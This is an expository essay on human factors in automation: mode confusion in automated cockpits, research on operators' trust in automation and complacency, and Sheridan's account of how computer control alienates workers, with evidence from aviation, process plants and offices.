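Mode errors can also involve a value that someone entered hours earlier. One Boeing 737-300 crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet but levelled off at 29,000 on a controller's instructions, and did not update the altitude in the computer. The computer then did not start the descent when it was due. By the time the crew had worked out why and started down, the aircraft was well above its planned path, and the computer, operating as programmed, descended at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to it.

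### The accident record

The decline in terrain accidents is the best evidence that cockpit automation saved lives, because the warning system targeted one kind of accident and that kind became rarer. The system may not account for all of the decline, since in the later 1970s US controllers' radar also began to warn them when an aircraft was dangerously low, partly in response to the Everglades crash.

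Evidence on whole aircraft is harder to interpret. In *Flight International* in 1996, Learmount cited Boeing research that found a lower accident rate for highly automated airliners than for their predecessors. The newer aircraft also had better engines and other improvements, so the difference cannot be attributed to cockpit automation alone. Still, the lower rate makes it unlikely that the automation did great harm overall.

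He also reported NASA's finding that 60% of the altitude deviations in its incident reports had occurred in glass cockpits. This figure means little without knowing what share of flights those aircraft made. If they made 60% of the flights, their record was no worse than that of older types. NASA found no such difference for aircraft that strayed sideways from their course. The contrast fits the pilots' complaints, which were often about the modes that control altitude and speed, but voluntary reports are weak evidence of how often deviations happen.

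Orlady (1990), a retired airline captain, used Boeing's figures to argue that the industry had made almost no progress against crew-related accidents. He compared the record from 1959 to 1983 with the last ten years of that period. Because the periods overlap, the comparison understates any change. The data also end a year after the 767 entered service, so they can't show how the glass cockpit affected accidents.

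Pilots came to accept the new aircraft. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Transition to Glass* (1999), which Wiener wrote with two colleagues, followed volunteer pilots at Continental Airlines as they moved to the 757 in the mid-1990s. These pilots were more positive about automation and less worried about the training than those in earlier studies, although they still feared losing basic flying skills and having too little time to look outside. Of the 147 pilots who completed the first questionnaire, 99 completed the last, and those who dropped out may have been less content.

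Automated airliners have probably been safer than the ones they replaced, but their crews have had some accidents that could not have happened in the older aircraft. The evidence therefore supports neither a return to older cockpits nor the hope that automation would eliminate human error.

### Mode confusion in 2025 and 2026

In 1994 an Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after a pilot tried to overpower its autopilot. Learmount reported that the crash finally led the FAA to set up a broad review of automated cockpits. By then Victor Riley of the avionics company Honeywell wanted a revolution in cockpit design, with displays as easy to understand as those of a personal computer. Boeing had just taken the opposite course with its 777, keeping the cockpit close to what pilots already knew, partly to shorten training for those moving from other aircraft types. This was a sensible way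 to avoid one kind of confusion, but it preserved the existing modes and displays.

Airlines have mostly worked on training and procedures since then. In late 2005 CAST, a joint safety team of the US government and the aviation industry, set up a group to write a model automation policy for airlines. The aim was to reduce how often pilots became confused about which mode the automation was in and let an aircraft become dangerously slow, fast, high or low.

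Mode confusion was still a familiar problem in 2025 and 2026. Airliners, including new ones, still relied on a flight management system, selectable modes and a small display that named them. Avi-Go's undated article *Automation Surprise* describes a survey in which 145 airline pilots reported an average of two mode confusions each per year. Vertical navigation, which manages climbs and descents, was the largest source. It was also a common complaint among 737-300 pilots in the early 1990s.

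A pilot who makes 300 flights a year and confuses modes twice does so once every 150 flights. Fatal accidents are far rarer than that, so almost all of these confusions must end harmlessly. A falling accident rate is therefore a poor measure of whether pilots understand their modes better than they did in 1985.

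## Trust in automation and complacency

Trust is an operator's expectation that an automatic system will do its job. It affects both whether she uses the system and how often she checks it. A pilot whose autopilot seldom confuses her has good reason to rely on it, and more reason to check it less after each uneventful flight. By contrast, Ferrell and Sheridan's operators in 1967 kept turning on the display to watch subroutines they doubted. In the 1980s, psychologists began asking operators to rate their trust in automatic systems.

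### Muir's account of trust

In 1987 Bonnie Muir, a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, proposed that trust in a machine has the same parts as trust in a person. She worked with Neville Moray, who had served with Sheridan and Curry on the panel of the National Research Council workshop on supervisory control. Muir took the parts of trust from the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna, who had studied couples. The table shows how each part applies to a husband and to an automatic pump.

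| Part of trust | A husband | An automatic pump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictability | He usually comes home when he says he will | It has reached the flow she set on each of the last ten runs |
| Dependability | He is a reliable man, who kept his word when it cost him something | It is a good pump, which coped when the pressure dropped |
| Faith | He would stand by her in a crisis they have never faced | It would cope with a breakdown nobody has tried |

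Muir expected trust in a machine to grow in this order because each part requires the operator to extrapolate further from what she has seen. Muir also drew on the sociologist Bernard Barber, who had distinguished between expecting someone to be competent and expecting them to act responsibly. An operator might trust a pump to work well and still suspect that its designers cared more about output than safety.

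Muir wanted operators' trust in a machine to match what the machine could do, which she called calibration. An operator who trusts a poor machine too much will miss its faults, and one who trusts a good machine too little will do work by hand that the machine would do better. She advised designers to make it easier to see how trustworthy a machine is, and to find out which part of a user's trust is wrong before trying to correct it.

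### The pasteurisation plant

Muir tested these ideas on a simulated plant in which a pump moves raw milk through a heater. If the milk is not hot enough, a valve sends it back to be heated again, and if it gets too hot, it spoils. Operators could leave the pump on automatic or control it manually. Muir made some pumps deliver the wrong flow or display it incorrectly, and asked the operators to rate their trust.

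In two experiments published in 1996, Muir and Moray found that operators based their trust in an automated pump mainly on how competent it seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even a fault that made no difference to the plant's output. Operators who distrusted one function of a pump also came to distrust its other functions, but their distrust did not spread to separate equipment. They tended to use the automation when they trusted it and to control the plant by hand when they did not.

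To test the order in which trust grows, the experimenters checked which rating (predictability, dependability or faith) best predicted overall trust at each stage. They expected predictability to matter first, but *Revisiting Trust in Machines* notes that the results suggested the opposite order, with faith first. That makes some sense, since a new operator has no record of the pump's behaviour to go on.

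Later experiments found neither order. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, followed Muir and Moray's procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability predicted trust best. Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, got the same result in two experiments, one with engineering students like those in the original study. FORRT's atlas of replications, in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II*, lists the 2021 study as a failure to replicate.

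Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, also found that dependability mattered most to drivers supervising a partly automated car. This agreement is useful, but the research teams overlap, and one of Lee's studies had only 12 participants. People who think a pump is dependable probably also think it is predictable, so in a small sample, which rating predicts trust best can be due to chance. The claim that trust grows in fixed stages is therefore weak, whatever order is proposed.

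### Trust against self-confidence

Operators who trust an automatic pump may still prefer to run it themselves. For his thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), which Moray supervised at the University of Illinois, John Lee asked operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant to rate both their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. They could leave each of the plant's three controllers on automatic or take it over. Lee introduced faults, some temporary and some continuing.

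The effect of a fault on trust spread over several trials. A simple equation with invented numbers shows what this means for a fault that passes:

*T*(*t*) = 0.6 · *T*(*t* − 1) + 3.2 − 3 · *F*(*t*)

In a simple model of trust, an operator's trust in a machine falls from 8 out of 10 to 5 after a single fault. If the machine then works perfectly, her trust recovers gradually, to 6.2, 6.9 and 7.4 over the next three trials. Lee's own models were more elaborate, but they also included the effect of earlier trials on present trust.

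The main finding, which Lee and Moray published in 1994, is that operators tend to use automatic control when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own skill, and manual control otherwise. Suppose two operators both rate their trust in an automatic pump at 6. One rates her confidence in her own skill at 4 and leaves the pump on automatic, while the other rates hers at 8 and switches to manual control. A manager who saw only the second operator might wrongly conclude that she distrusted the pump and buy a better one, which she would also control manually.

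In Lee's thesis, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of the three controllers. Another experiment, with different faults, gave similar results. The biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation. Because the model included them, trust and self-confidence alone would explain less than these figures suggest. Operators' ratings may also partly result from their choices, since someone who has just switched a pump off has a reason to rate it poorly.

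The comparison of trust with self-confidence explains operators' choices less well when the process is going badly. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) examined what operators did before severe accidents in the simulated plant. Operators switched to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when a disturbance made manual control difficult. The rest kept manual control even when this led to a catastrophic failure. If they were comparing trust with self-confidence, their own failures should have lowered their confidence until they handed over. Perhaps it fell too slowly, or handing over during an emergency seemed riskier than carrying on.

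In Lee's last experiment, operators looked more often at automation they did not trust than at automation they did. Looking less often saves time if the automation deserves trust, but is complacent otherwise.

### What investigators meant by complacency

Safety investigators used the word "complacency" before psychologists had tried to measure it. The 1976 coding manual for NASA's incident reports defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" (quoted in Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*).

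To call a crew complacent, an analyst has to decide whether they were self-satisfied, whether they stopped watching and whether they were unjustified in assuming that the equipment was working. An incident report may show only that they missed something. An analyst who knows that the equipment failed will also find it easy to call the crew's assumption unjustified, even if the equipment had worked on the previous thousand flights.

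Wiener and Curry quoted a flight training manager who thought automation had "a tendency to breed inactivity or complacency". He had noticed it in "good conscientious" first officers, above average in ability, who had spent as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. When they moved back to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, they seemed passive. His airline doubled their training time on the route.

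The manager had seen many pilots, and an airline does not double its training time lightly. But a pilot who waits for the 707 to do something the L-1011 did by itself may have lost some skill or be acting from habit rather than self-satisfaction. The letter also does not compare these pilots with first officers who had never flown the L-1011.

### The conjecture about middling reliability

Wiener and Curry also considered how the reliability of automation affects the operator monitoring it. If the automation fails often, the operator expects faults and gets good at handling them, but if it hardly ever fails, there are few to handle. They suggested that equipment of intermediate reliability could be "quite insidious", because it gives an impression of high reliability and the operator may be unable to cope when it fails.

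The table uses invented numbers to show why the middle could be worst. Each system handles 1,000 events.

| Automation | Events it gets wrong | Share of these the operator misses | Errors nobody catches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| Middling | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Very good | 1 | 90% | About 1 |

In this example, moving from poor to middling automation makes the whole system worse, even though the equipment makes far fewer errors, because the operator's attention falls faster than the number of errors. If she missed only 5% of the middling system's errors, fewer than three would get through. Wiener and Curry presented the idea as plausible in a list of research questions, and did not say how reliable "intermediate" equipment would be.

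### Constant and varying reliability

Parasuraman and his group tested the effect of reliability in an experiment they reported in 1992. In it, 24 adults did three tasks on one screen. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps on and off, and watched four meters for faults.

The computer handled most of the meter faults, which were shifts in a pointer's usual position. For these, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the shifted pointer and press a key before the fault cleared itself.

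Each person did 12 ten-minute blocks over four sessions, and each block contained 16 faults. For some people, the computer caught 14 faults in every block (87.5%), and for others it caught 9 (56.25%). For the rest, it alternated between the two rates from block to block.

The researchers predicted that unchanging automation would make people less watchful. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that routine and repetition strengthen that view. People whose automation keeps changing have less chance to settle on a fixed view.

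The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block people with varying automation caught significantly more of the faults that the computer missed. Their detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last two blocks, people who had had constant automation improved but did not catch up with the others.

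The result does not support the conjecture about middling reliability. Among people whose automation had constant reliability, it made no significant difference whether the computer caught 87.5% or 56.25% of the faults, which surprised the researchers. The less reliable computer missed seven faults every ten minutes, often enough that people should have expected it to fail. However, the groups were small, and neither computer was nearly as reliable as an airliner's autopilot. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that complacency could still harm performance when automation was 99% reliable or better, but had not tested this.

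The detection rate for missed faults is also a poor measure, by itself, of the whole system's safety. Suppose one person catches 40% of the faults that the better computer misses, and another catches 80% of the faults that the poorer computer misses. With their computers, they catch an average of 14.8 and 14.6 of 16 faults, respectively. The system with the less watchful person does slightly better, but it would do worse if the computer failed altogether.

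Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with a total of 40 people. When people had three tasks to do, those using automation of constant reliability did substantially worse after about 20 minutes than those using automation of varying reliability. When watching the meters was their only task, people caught faults very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. They could evidently see the faults, so the problem was how they divided their attention.

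An earlier experiment in the 1992 report supports the same conclusion. A computer took over one task at a time and was programmed to make occasional errors, such as letting the target drift. Afterwards, people reported noticing half of the errors in tracking, 40% in watching the meters and a quarter in managing the fuel. They may have noticed some of the other errors and forgotten them.

The difference between constant and varying reliability is hard to use in design, because designers would not make a warning system periodically less reliable to keep its operator alert. They can instead switch the task between the automation and the operator. In 1996 Parasuraman and two colleagues found that people who took back the monitoring task for ten minutes caught more of the automation's failures afterwards.

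### Moray's objection

Moray thought that experiments of this kind had not shown complacency. He and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote in 2000, in an article quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". A person with three tasks cannot watch the meters all the time, so even someone who divided her attention perfectly would miss some faults. To show that an operator was complacent, researchers would have to show that she looked at the meters less often than an optimal observer would.

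Using the experiment's numbers, if a glance at the meters always reveals a fault and each fault lasts ten seconds, a person who looks every 12 seconds catches 83% of the faults, and one who looks every 25 seconds catches 40%. The second person is complacent only if she should have looked more often, which in Sheridan's 1970 model depends on the value of each look.

If the computer misses two faults in ten minutes, an operator who checks the meters every ten seconds has a 1 in 30 chance of finding a fault on each look. If it misses seven, the chance is about 1 in 9. If catching a fault is worth more than 30 looks, she should check every ten seconds in both cases and catch every fault. If it is worth fewer than about nine looks, she should ignore the meters in both cases. In between, she should check them only with the poorer computer. It is unclear from the instructions which of these applies,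 because the researchers told people to focus on the joystick and the fuel but also to find and correct every fault that the computer missed.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an optimal way of looking during a multi-task flight simulation of this kind and compares people's behaviour with it. In the model, the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. In earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation departed further from that strategy than the others did. But they became more efficient over time, and the researchers thought complacency should have had the opposite effect. This is the right kind of test, though its result depends on the penalties the researchers assigned to missed faults and to looks.

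Parasuraman's side can reply that people with varying automation caught far more faults without doing significantly worse at tracking or managing the fuel. Both groups had also caught most faults when they monitored by hand, so people with constant automation could apparently have watched the meters more closely without doing much worse at the other tasks. That makes it harder to argue that they were dividing their attention in the best way. However, scores on the fuel task varied widely between people, so 24 participants may have been too few to reveal a modest drop in performance.

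In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described complacency as a shift of attention, in which people with several tasks look away from the one that the automation is doing. They cited evidence from eye movements as well as missed faults. In one study, an automatic aid failed to report a conflict, and the air traffic controllers who missed it had looked at the radar less than those who caught it.

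This comes closer to what Moray wanted because it measures where people look. It shows that the controllers who missed the conflict looked less than their colleagues, but not that they looked too little. The term "complacency" therefore describes a pattern of attention fairly well, but it is a poor reason to blame anyone.

### Evidence from 2025

In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary on existing research, Sharpe (2025) argues that nobody can stay perfectly vigilant, whatever their training or willpower. Attention declines quickly even in military personnel and experienced meditators, so designers should build systems that allow for lapses. This is a further reason not to treat lapses as a character flaw, but it explains only part of what Parasuraman found. His participants did very well when they had nothing else to do, and better alertness would not have given those with other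 tasks more time to look at the meters.

In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft published a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work. The survey draws on Bainbridge's ironies, and its results resemble the finding from the pasteurisation plant. People with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its work, while people with more confidence in their own ability reported thinking more critically. The survey relied on self-reports and did not measure how often the AI was wrong. Moray would have pointed out that someone who barely checks an AI's summary of a routine meeting may be checking it as much as she should.

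## Sheridan on alienation and the social effects of computer control

An operator who checks her automation as often as she should may still dislike how it has changed her job. Sheridan wrote about this problem in 1980 in "Computer Control and Human Alienation", an article for MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. In *Automation as alien*, Sheridan (2014) recalled describing several ways in which computers had alienated their users. People often did not understand how the automation worked or why it acted as it did, and so did not quite trust it.

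Long before Sheridan, Karl Marx used the word "alienation" to mean factory workers' loss of control over their labour and what they made. Sheridan used it for a wider range of effects, some of which could trouble an operator even if the employer was considerate.

### Six forms of alienation, or twelve

Sheridan's late-1980s essay on forty-five years of man-machine systems lists six meanings of the word, and his short notes on automation for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society list twelve. The table matches the two lists.

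| The essay | The notes |
| --- | --- |
| No hands-on contact with the product | Separation from the task in space and time |
| Different work, which may bring loss of skill and identity | Loss of skill |
| Not understanding what the machine will do next | Technological illiteracy; mystification and misplaced trust |
| Feeling dependent on the machine and so inferior to it | Intimidation by the computer's power |
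| Feeling enslaved by the machine | Feeling enslaved |
| Abandoning responsibility for what the machine does | Spreading or abandoning responsibility |
| | Losing one's job, or fearing to |
| | Erratic mental workload |
| | Central control by managers, with less for workers |
| | Less contact with other people |
| | A sense of not being productive |

The essay's six meanings of alienation all concern one person and her machine. Three of the five other forms in the notes depend on her employer or colleagues, who hardly appear in the essay's list.

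Both lists mix changes that an outsider could observe, such as the loss of a skill, with feelings that only the operator can report, such as a sense of enslavement. Either can occur without the other. Sheridan counted dependence among the ingredients of trust in a machine, although in the essay it was a source of alienation. An operator whose pump never fails may depend on it comfortably and report that she likes her job even if she could no longer run the plant by hand, so a survey of job satisfaction would miss her loss of skill.

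Sheridan's 1992 book, *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control*, was a source for an MIT course on the subject. The course slides, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Social Implications*, divide the problems into individual and social ones. The individual problems include loss of skill and identity. The social problems include threats to privacy, reduced social contact and smart weapons, and can affect people outside the control room who never chose to use the machine.

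### The machine or the employer

Sociologists had long disagreed about whether technology alienates workers. Haddad and Senter (2017), in *The Relationship of Technology to Workers' Alienation*, trace the pessimistic view to Marx, C. Wright Mills and Harry Braverman, and contrast it with Robert Blauner's. In *Alienation and Freedom* (1964), Blauner compared four American industries. He found that workers on car assembly lines were the most alienated, while operators in automated chemical plants, who monitored a process as a team, had more freedom and a better sense of what their work was for. Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) was in effect a reply, arguing that employers used machinery to take the planning of work away from workers, which made them cheaper and easier to control.

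These accounts describe the supervisor of an automatic plant as either the freest industrial worker or a watcher with nothing left to decide. Sheridan's lists could support Braverman's view, but he does not share Braverman's theory of the motives behind automation. He wrote that using telerobots at work was "likely to be alienating", as though the machines themselves caused the alienation.

Noble (1979), in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, objected to that way of thinking, which treats technology as a cause whose social effects follow automatically. His example was the automatic machine tool. Engineers in the 1940s had a method called record-playback, in which a skilled machinist made one part by hand while a tape recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. This was similar to showing SUPERMAN a position with the master arm. Industry instead adopted numerical control, in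 which a programmer in an office described the part in numbers. Noble argued that managers liked this partly because it moved control of the work off the shop floor.

There was also a technical reason, since numerical control could cut complicated aircraft parts that no machinist could make by hand. But that does not explain why the machinist could not also be the programmer. In the early 1980s Arndt Sorge and three colleagues compared factories in Britain and West Germany that used computer-controlled machine tools. The German factories more often let operators do some of the programming, while the British ones tended to leave it to a separate department. The machines were much the same, so the difference is hard to explain by the technology alone.

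### What happened to skill

Shoshana Zuboff studied such changes in offices. *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) draws on fieldwork in several large organisations and opens with four workers, including an airline pilot and a bill collector.

The pilot, whom she calls Thomas Lindstrom, is bored and angry because he has to "babysit a control panel". He is not typical of pilots, since most of the Boeing 767 pilots Curry surveyed two years later enjoyed the new aircraft more than older ones. Zuboff quotes office workers and printers at length but no pilots.

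Her bill collector, Gerry Alvarez, is a stronger case. He had spent more than ten years learning how to coax money out of particular customers of a chain of discount stores. Then the company installed a computer that distributed the accounts at random, so he could no longer get to know any of them well. He thought anyone could now do the job. Collectors who could not keep up with the flow of accounts typed in work they had not done, and managers saw high productivity figures that monthly revenue did not match.

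The computer could instead have given each collector the same accounts every month, with a fuller history than any card file. When Zuboff asked managers why they had designed the system to replace judgement, they said they had tried to "put Bill Smith's brains into the computer". Smith had run collections for thirty years and knew the work better than anyone. He also believed that people no longer wanted to work, and Zuboff found that attitude built into the system along with his knowledge.

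Other changes in the collectors' work came more from the technology. Because the files were on a screen, they had little reason to get up, and they complained of eye problems and fatigue from reading the screen all day.

Zuboff does not report how many people she interviewed or how many were content, so her cases show what can happen but not how common it was. *New Technology, Job Content, and Worker Alienation* (1988), by the sociologist Steven Vallas, offers broader evidence on the American communications industry, from official occupational statistics and a survey of what people did in their jobs. The industry's work became more skilled between 1950 and 1980, as Blauner would have expected, but then became less skilled. The industry was also moving rapidly from monopoly to competition in these years, so new pressure on costs may have caused some of the loss of skill.

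The evidence from industrial plants is also mixed. Martin, Kivinen and colleagues (1991), in *Appropriate Automation Integrating Technical, Human, Organizational, Economic and Cultural Factors*, wrote that empirical data had proven the loss of skill among workers whom automation had reduced to machine operators. But they also cited case studies by Thomas Cummings and Melvin Blumberg, who found that new manufacturing processes demanded more of employees because they had to handle unforeseen events. Both claims can be true because, as Bainbridge had already described, an operator may have less routine work but need more knowledge when something goes wrong. If her employer plans her job around the routine work, she will lose the skill she needs in those situations.

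Some plants gave operators more scope. Large refineries and chemical works typically had operators in a central control room who directed others out in the plant. Martin and colleagues describe a tendency to copy this in smaller factories, where it worked badly because much of the equipment was open and someone had to look into it and adjust it on the spot. Operators there did better as a self-organising group of equals who worked both in the control room and at the machines. Managers still had to choose this arrangement, even though the equipment favoured it.

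Zuboff described something similar in paper mills in her 1988 book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine*. Operators who had judged pulp by its feel and smell now had to judge it from numbers on a screen, and many felt lost. In one mill, however, a system that showed operators the running cost of production let them find savings themselves, which unsettled some of their managers. She described one future in which managers keep the new knowledge to themselves and employees stop feeling responsible for the work, and another in which managers share it.

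Among the recent findings, the tests of airline pilots give the best support to Sheridan's worry about skill, especially the skill of thinking ahead.

### Remote work and watchful screens

Printers working on linotype machines could see each line of metal type as they cast it. After a newspaper moved them to computer terminals, one told Zuboff about no longer knowing where the letters went. Staff at a bank branch kept filling in paper tickets that the computer had made unnecessary, against the wishes of top management. They said at first that the tickets were a backup, but then their manager admitted that people needed something they could put their hands on.

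This is close to what Sheridan meant by separation from the product. The organisations lost time as well, since a data analyst who reworked the computer's figures by hand took almost twice as long over a report. That time was not necessarily wasted, because her computer sometimes mangled or lost her data.

Terminals also separated people from one another. Staff in a bank's credit office, who used to ask a colleague or supervisor for information, now looked it up on the terminal and complained of isolation, one of the effects on Sheridan's longer list. The designers had wanted them to feel more professional at private workstations, an aim that had nothing to do with control.

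Designers can work against isolation, as in the plan for a large refinery extension that Martin and colleagues describe. The extension would double the number of processing units, and because the units shared energy supplies, trouble in one would quickly spread. The designers therefore chose 13-inch screens over the more fashionable 19-inch ones, so that even two short operators could see each other over the consoles. The harder problem, which better equipment would not have solved, was that the operators belonged to two teams with separate supervisors, and this blocked the communication the plant would need. The remedy was to train them together under common supervisors.

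Employers could also use computers to monitor workers. A supervisor on foot sees only part of what workers do, so they can usually find a comfortable pace, but a terminal can record their output second by second. At Volvo's factory in Kalmar, Sweden, which the company had designed to make car assembly more humane, a computer flashed a red light when it found a quality problem. The workers protested and asked for a foreman to point out problems instead, because they could explain things to him and argue with him. Employees of the Bell telephone system organised a Job Pressures Day against monitoring and stress.

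Such evidence is hard to interpret because people may blame the computer for something else. Turkle (1980), in *Computer as Rorschach*, argued that what people think about computers can express other feelings, including alienation from politics and public institutions. An office worker who told Zuboff that she had to fight the machine on her desk every day may have been frustrated with her employer. Complaints about monitoring, at least, have some independent support from later research. In 2022 Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined the existing studies of electronic monitoring at work and found that it raised stress, with no evidence that it improved performance.

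### Understanding and responsibility

Mystification is the best supported of Sheridan's worries, and he was still writing about it in 2014. His example was the Asiana Airlines flight that struck the seawall at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot had chosen an autopilot mode to bring the aircraft down faster, but it began to climb because it was below the altitude selected earlier. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled back the thrust, which put the autothrottle into a mode that did not control speed. None of the three pilots watching noticed the change. Sheridan thought better training was one answer, but he also asked whether such systems had become too complicated for busy people to understand.

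Sheridan advised pilots and controllers to complain if they could not understand the automation's logic. Like the mathematician Norbert Wiener before him, he compared computers to the golem of Jewish legend, because both do what their makers tell them, which may not be what their makers want.

An operator who does not understand her machine may also stop feeling responsible for it. According to Martin and colleagues, a person can be responsible only if she has the knowledge to master a situation and the authority to act on it. They feared that people in complex systems would come to think "the system's in charge", leaving nobody in charge.

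Their own example suggests that operators do not always give in so easily. Suppose a refinery operator has learned never to let one temperature go above 435 degrees, because carbon would clog a vessel. A computer that calculates the most profitable settings advises her to raise it to 439 while increasing one flow by 0.7% and lowering a pressure by 0.8 bar. The other two changes make the higher temperature safe, but the computer gives only the numbers and does not explain how they relate to the clogging. She will still be held responsible for a blocked vessel, so she ignores the advice. She keeps her responsibility but loses the benefit of the computer. Simpler calculations that mention the limits she cares about might give her both.

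Distance may make it easier to abandon responsibility. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides cite Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told people to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. About 70% refused to continue to the end when they were in the closest contact with the victim, but only 35% refused when the victim was in another room. The slides apply this finding to operators of remote weapons, for whom it is reasonable evidence, but it has little bearing on a person who runs a distant pump and has no victim.

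Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not hand certain decisions to computers, even if computers became able to make them, because those decisions call for human wisdom and not calculation. Martin and colleagues wanted people to make the final decisions in matters of life and death because people cope better with the unexpected. Unlike Weizenbaum's argument, theirs gets weaker as computers get better at handling the unexpected. Sheridan was less definite. He thought that deciding what is good might be the last human role, but he ended his essay by asking how far to trust the machine, which leaves the limit open to revision.

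### Culture, and who gets a say

Sheridan expected the answer to vary from place to place. In 1981 he, Tibor Vámos of Hungary and Shuhei Aida of Japan spoke about adapting automation to people, culture and society at the world congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control in Kyoto. *Automatica* republished their paper in 1983, in the same issue as Bainbridge's "Ironies". To discuss how far automation should go, they ranked the degrees of assistance that a computer might give a supervisor. They thus returned to the earlier question of levels, but with performance as only one consideration.

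Japan shows why culture and circumstances matter. Kato (1982), in *State and Trend of Art of Robotics*, estimated that the country had 60 to 70% of the world's industrial robots, although its robot technology was not very different from America's. He attributed Japan's lead mainly to a labour shortage and to a society that had come to value welfare over efficiency. If he was right about the shortage, the fear of unemployment on Sheridan's longer list would have mattered less in a Japanese factory than in one where jobs were scarce.

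In 1984 Sheridan questioned twenty experts within the federation, some of them engineers who modelled operators mathematically and others specialists in the social effects of automation. According to a later interpretation of their answers, the engineers tended to regard variation between people as a nuisance, while the social specialists saw it as an asset. The engineers thought of change as something to implement, while the social specialists wanted workers to take part in it. Sheridan wrote that the two groups had talked over several years and agreed that both views were essential, though very hard to combine.

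His own remedies borrowed more from the second group. He wanted employers to educate operators and involve them in deciding whether to introduce such machines and, afterwards, how to use them. He thought hiring better-educated workers might also avoid alienation, but doubted that this would always be affordable, legal or ethical. He noted that many analysts of industrial accidents thought operators would have discovered the trouble themselves if their training and procedures had tolerated small errors. Zuboff recommended much the same participation, along with clearer career paths and new training where employers could not avoid the harm.

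Healy disagrees with part of this in *Marx and Digital Machines*, which uses Marx's theory to study digital work and argues that better technology and better user education are inherently faulty answers to its failures. That is too sweeping for a cockpit, where understanding the autothrottle makes a pilot safer. But it is a fair criticism of education as a remedy for what happened to the bill collectors. A course on the software would have taught Alvarez why his accounts changed every day, but it would not have given him a way to get them back.
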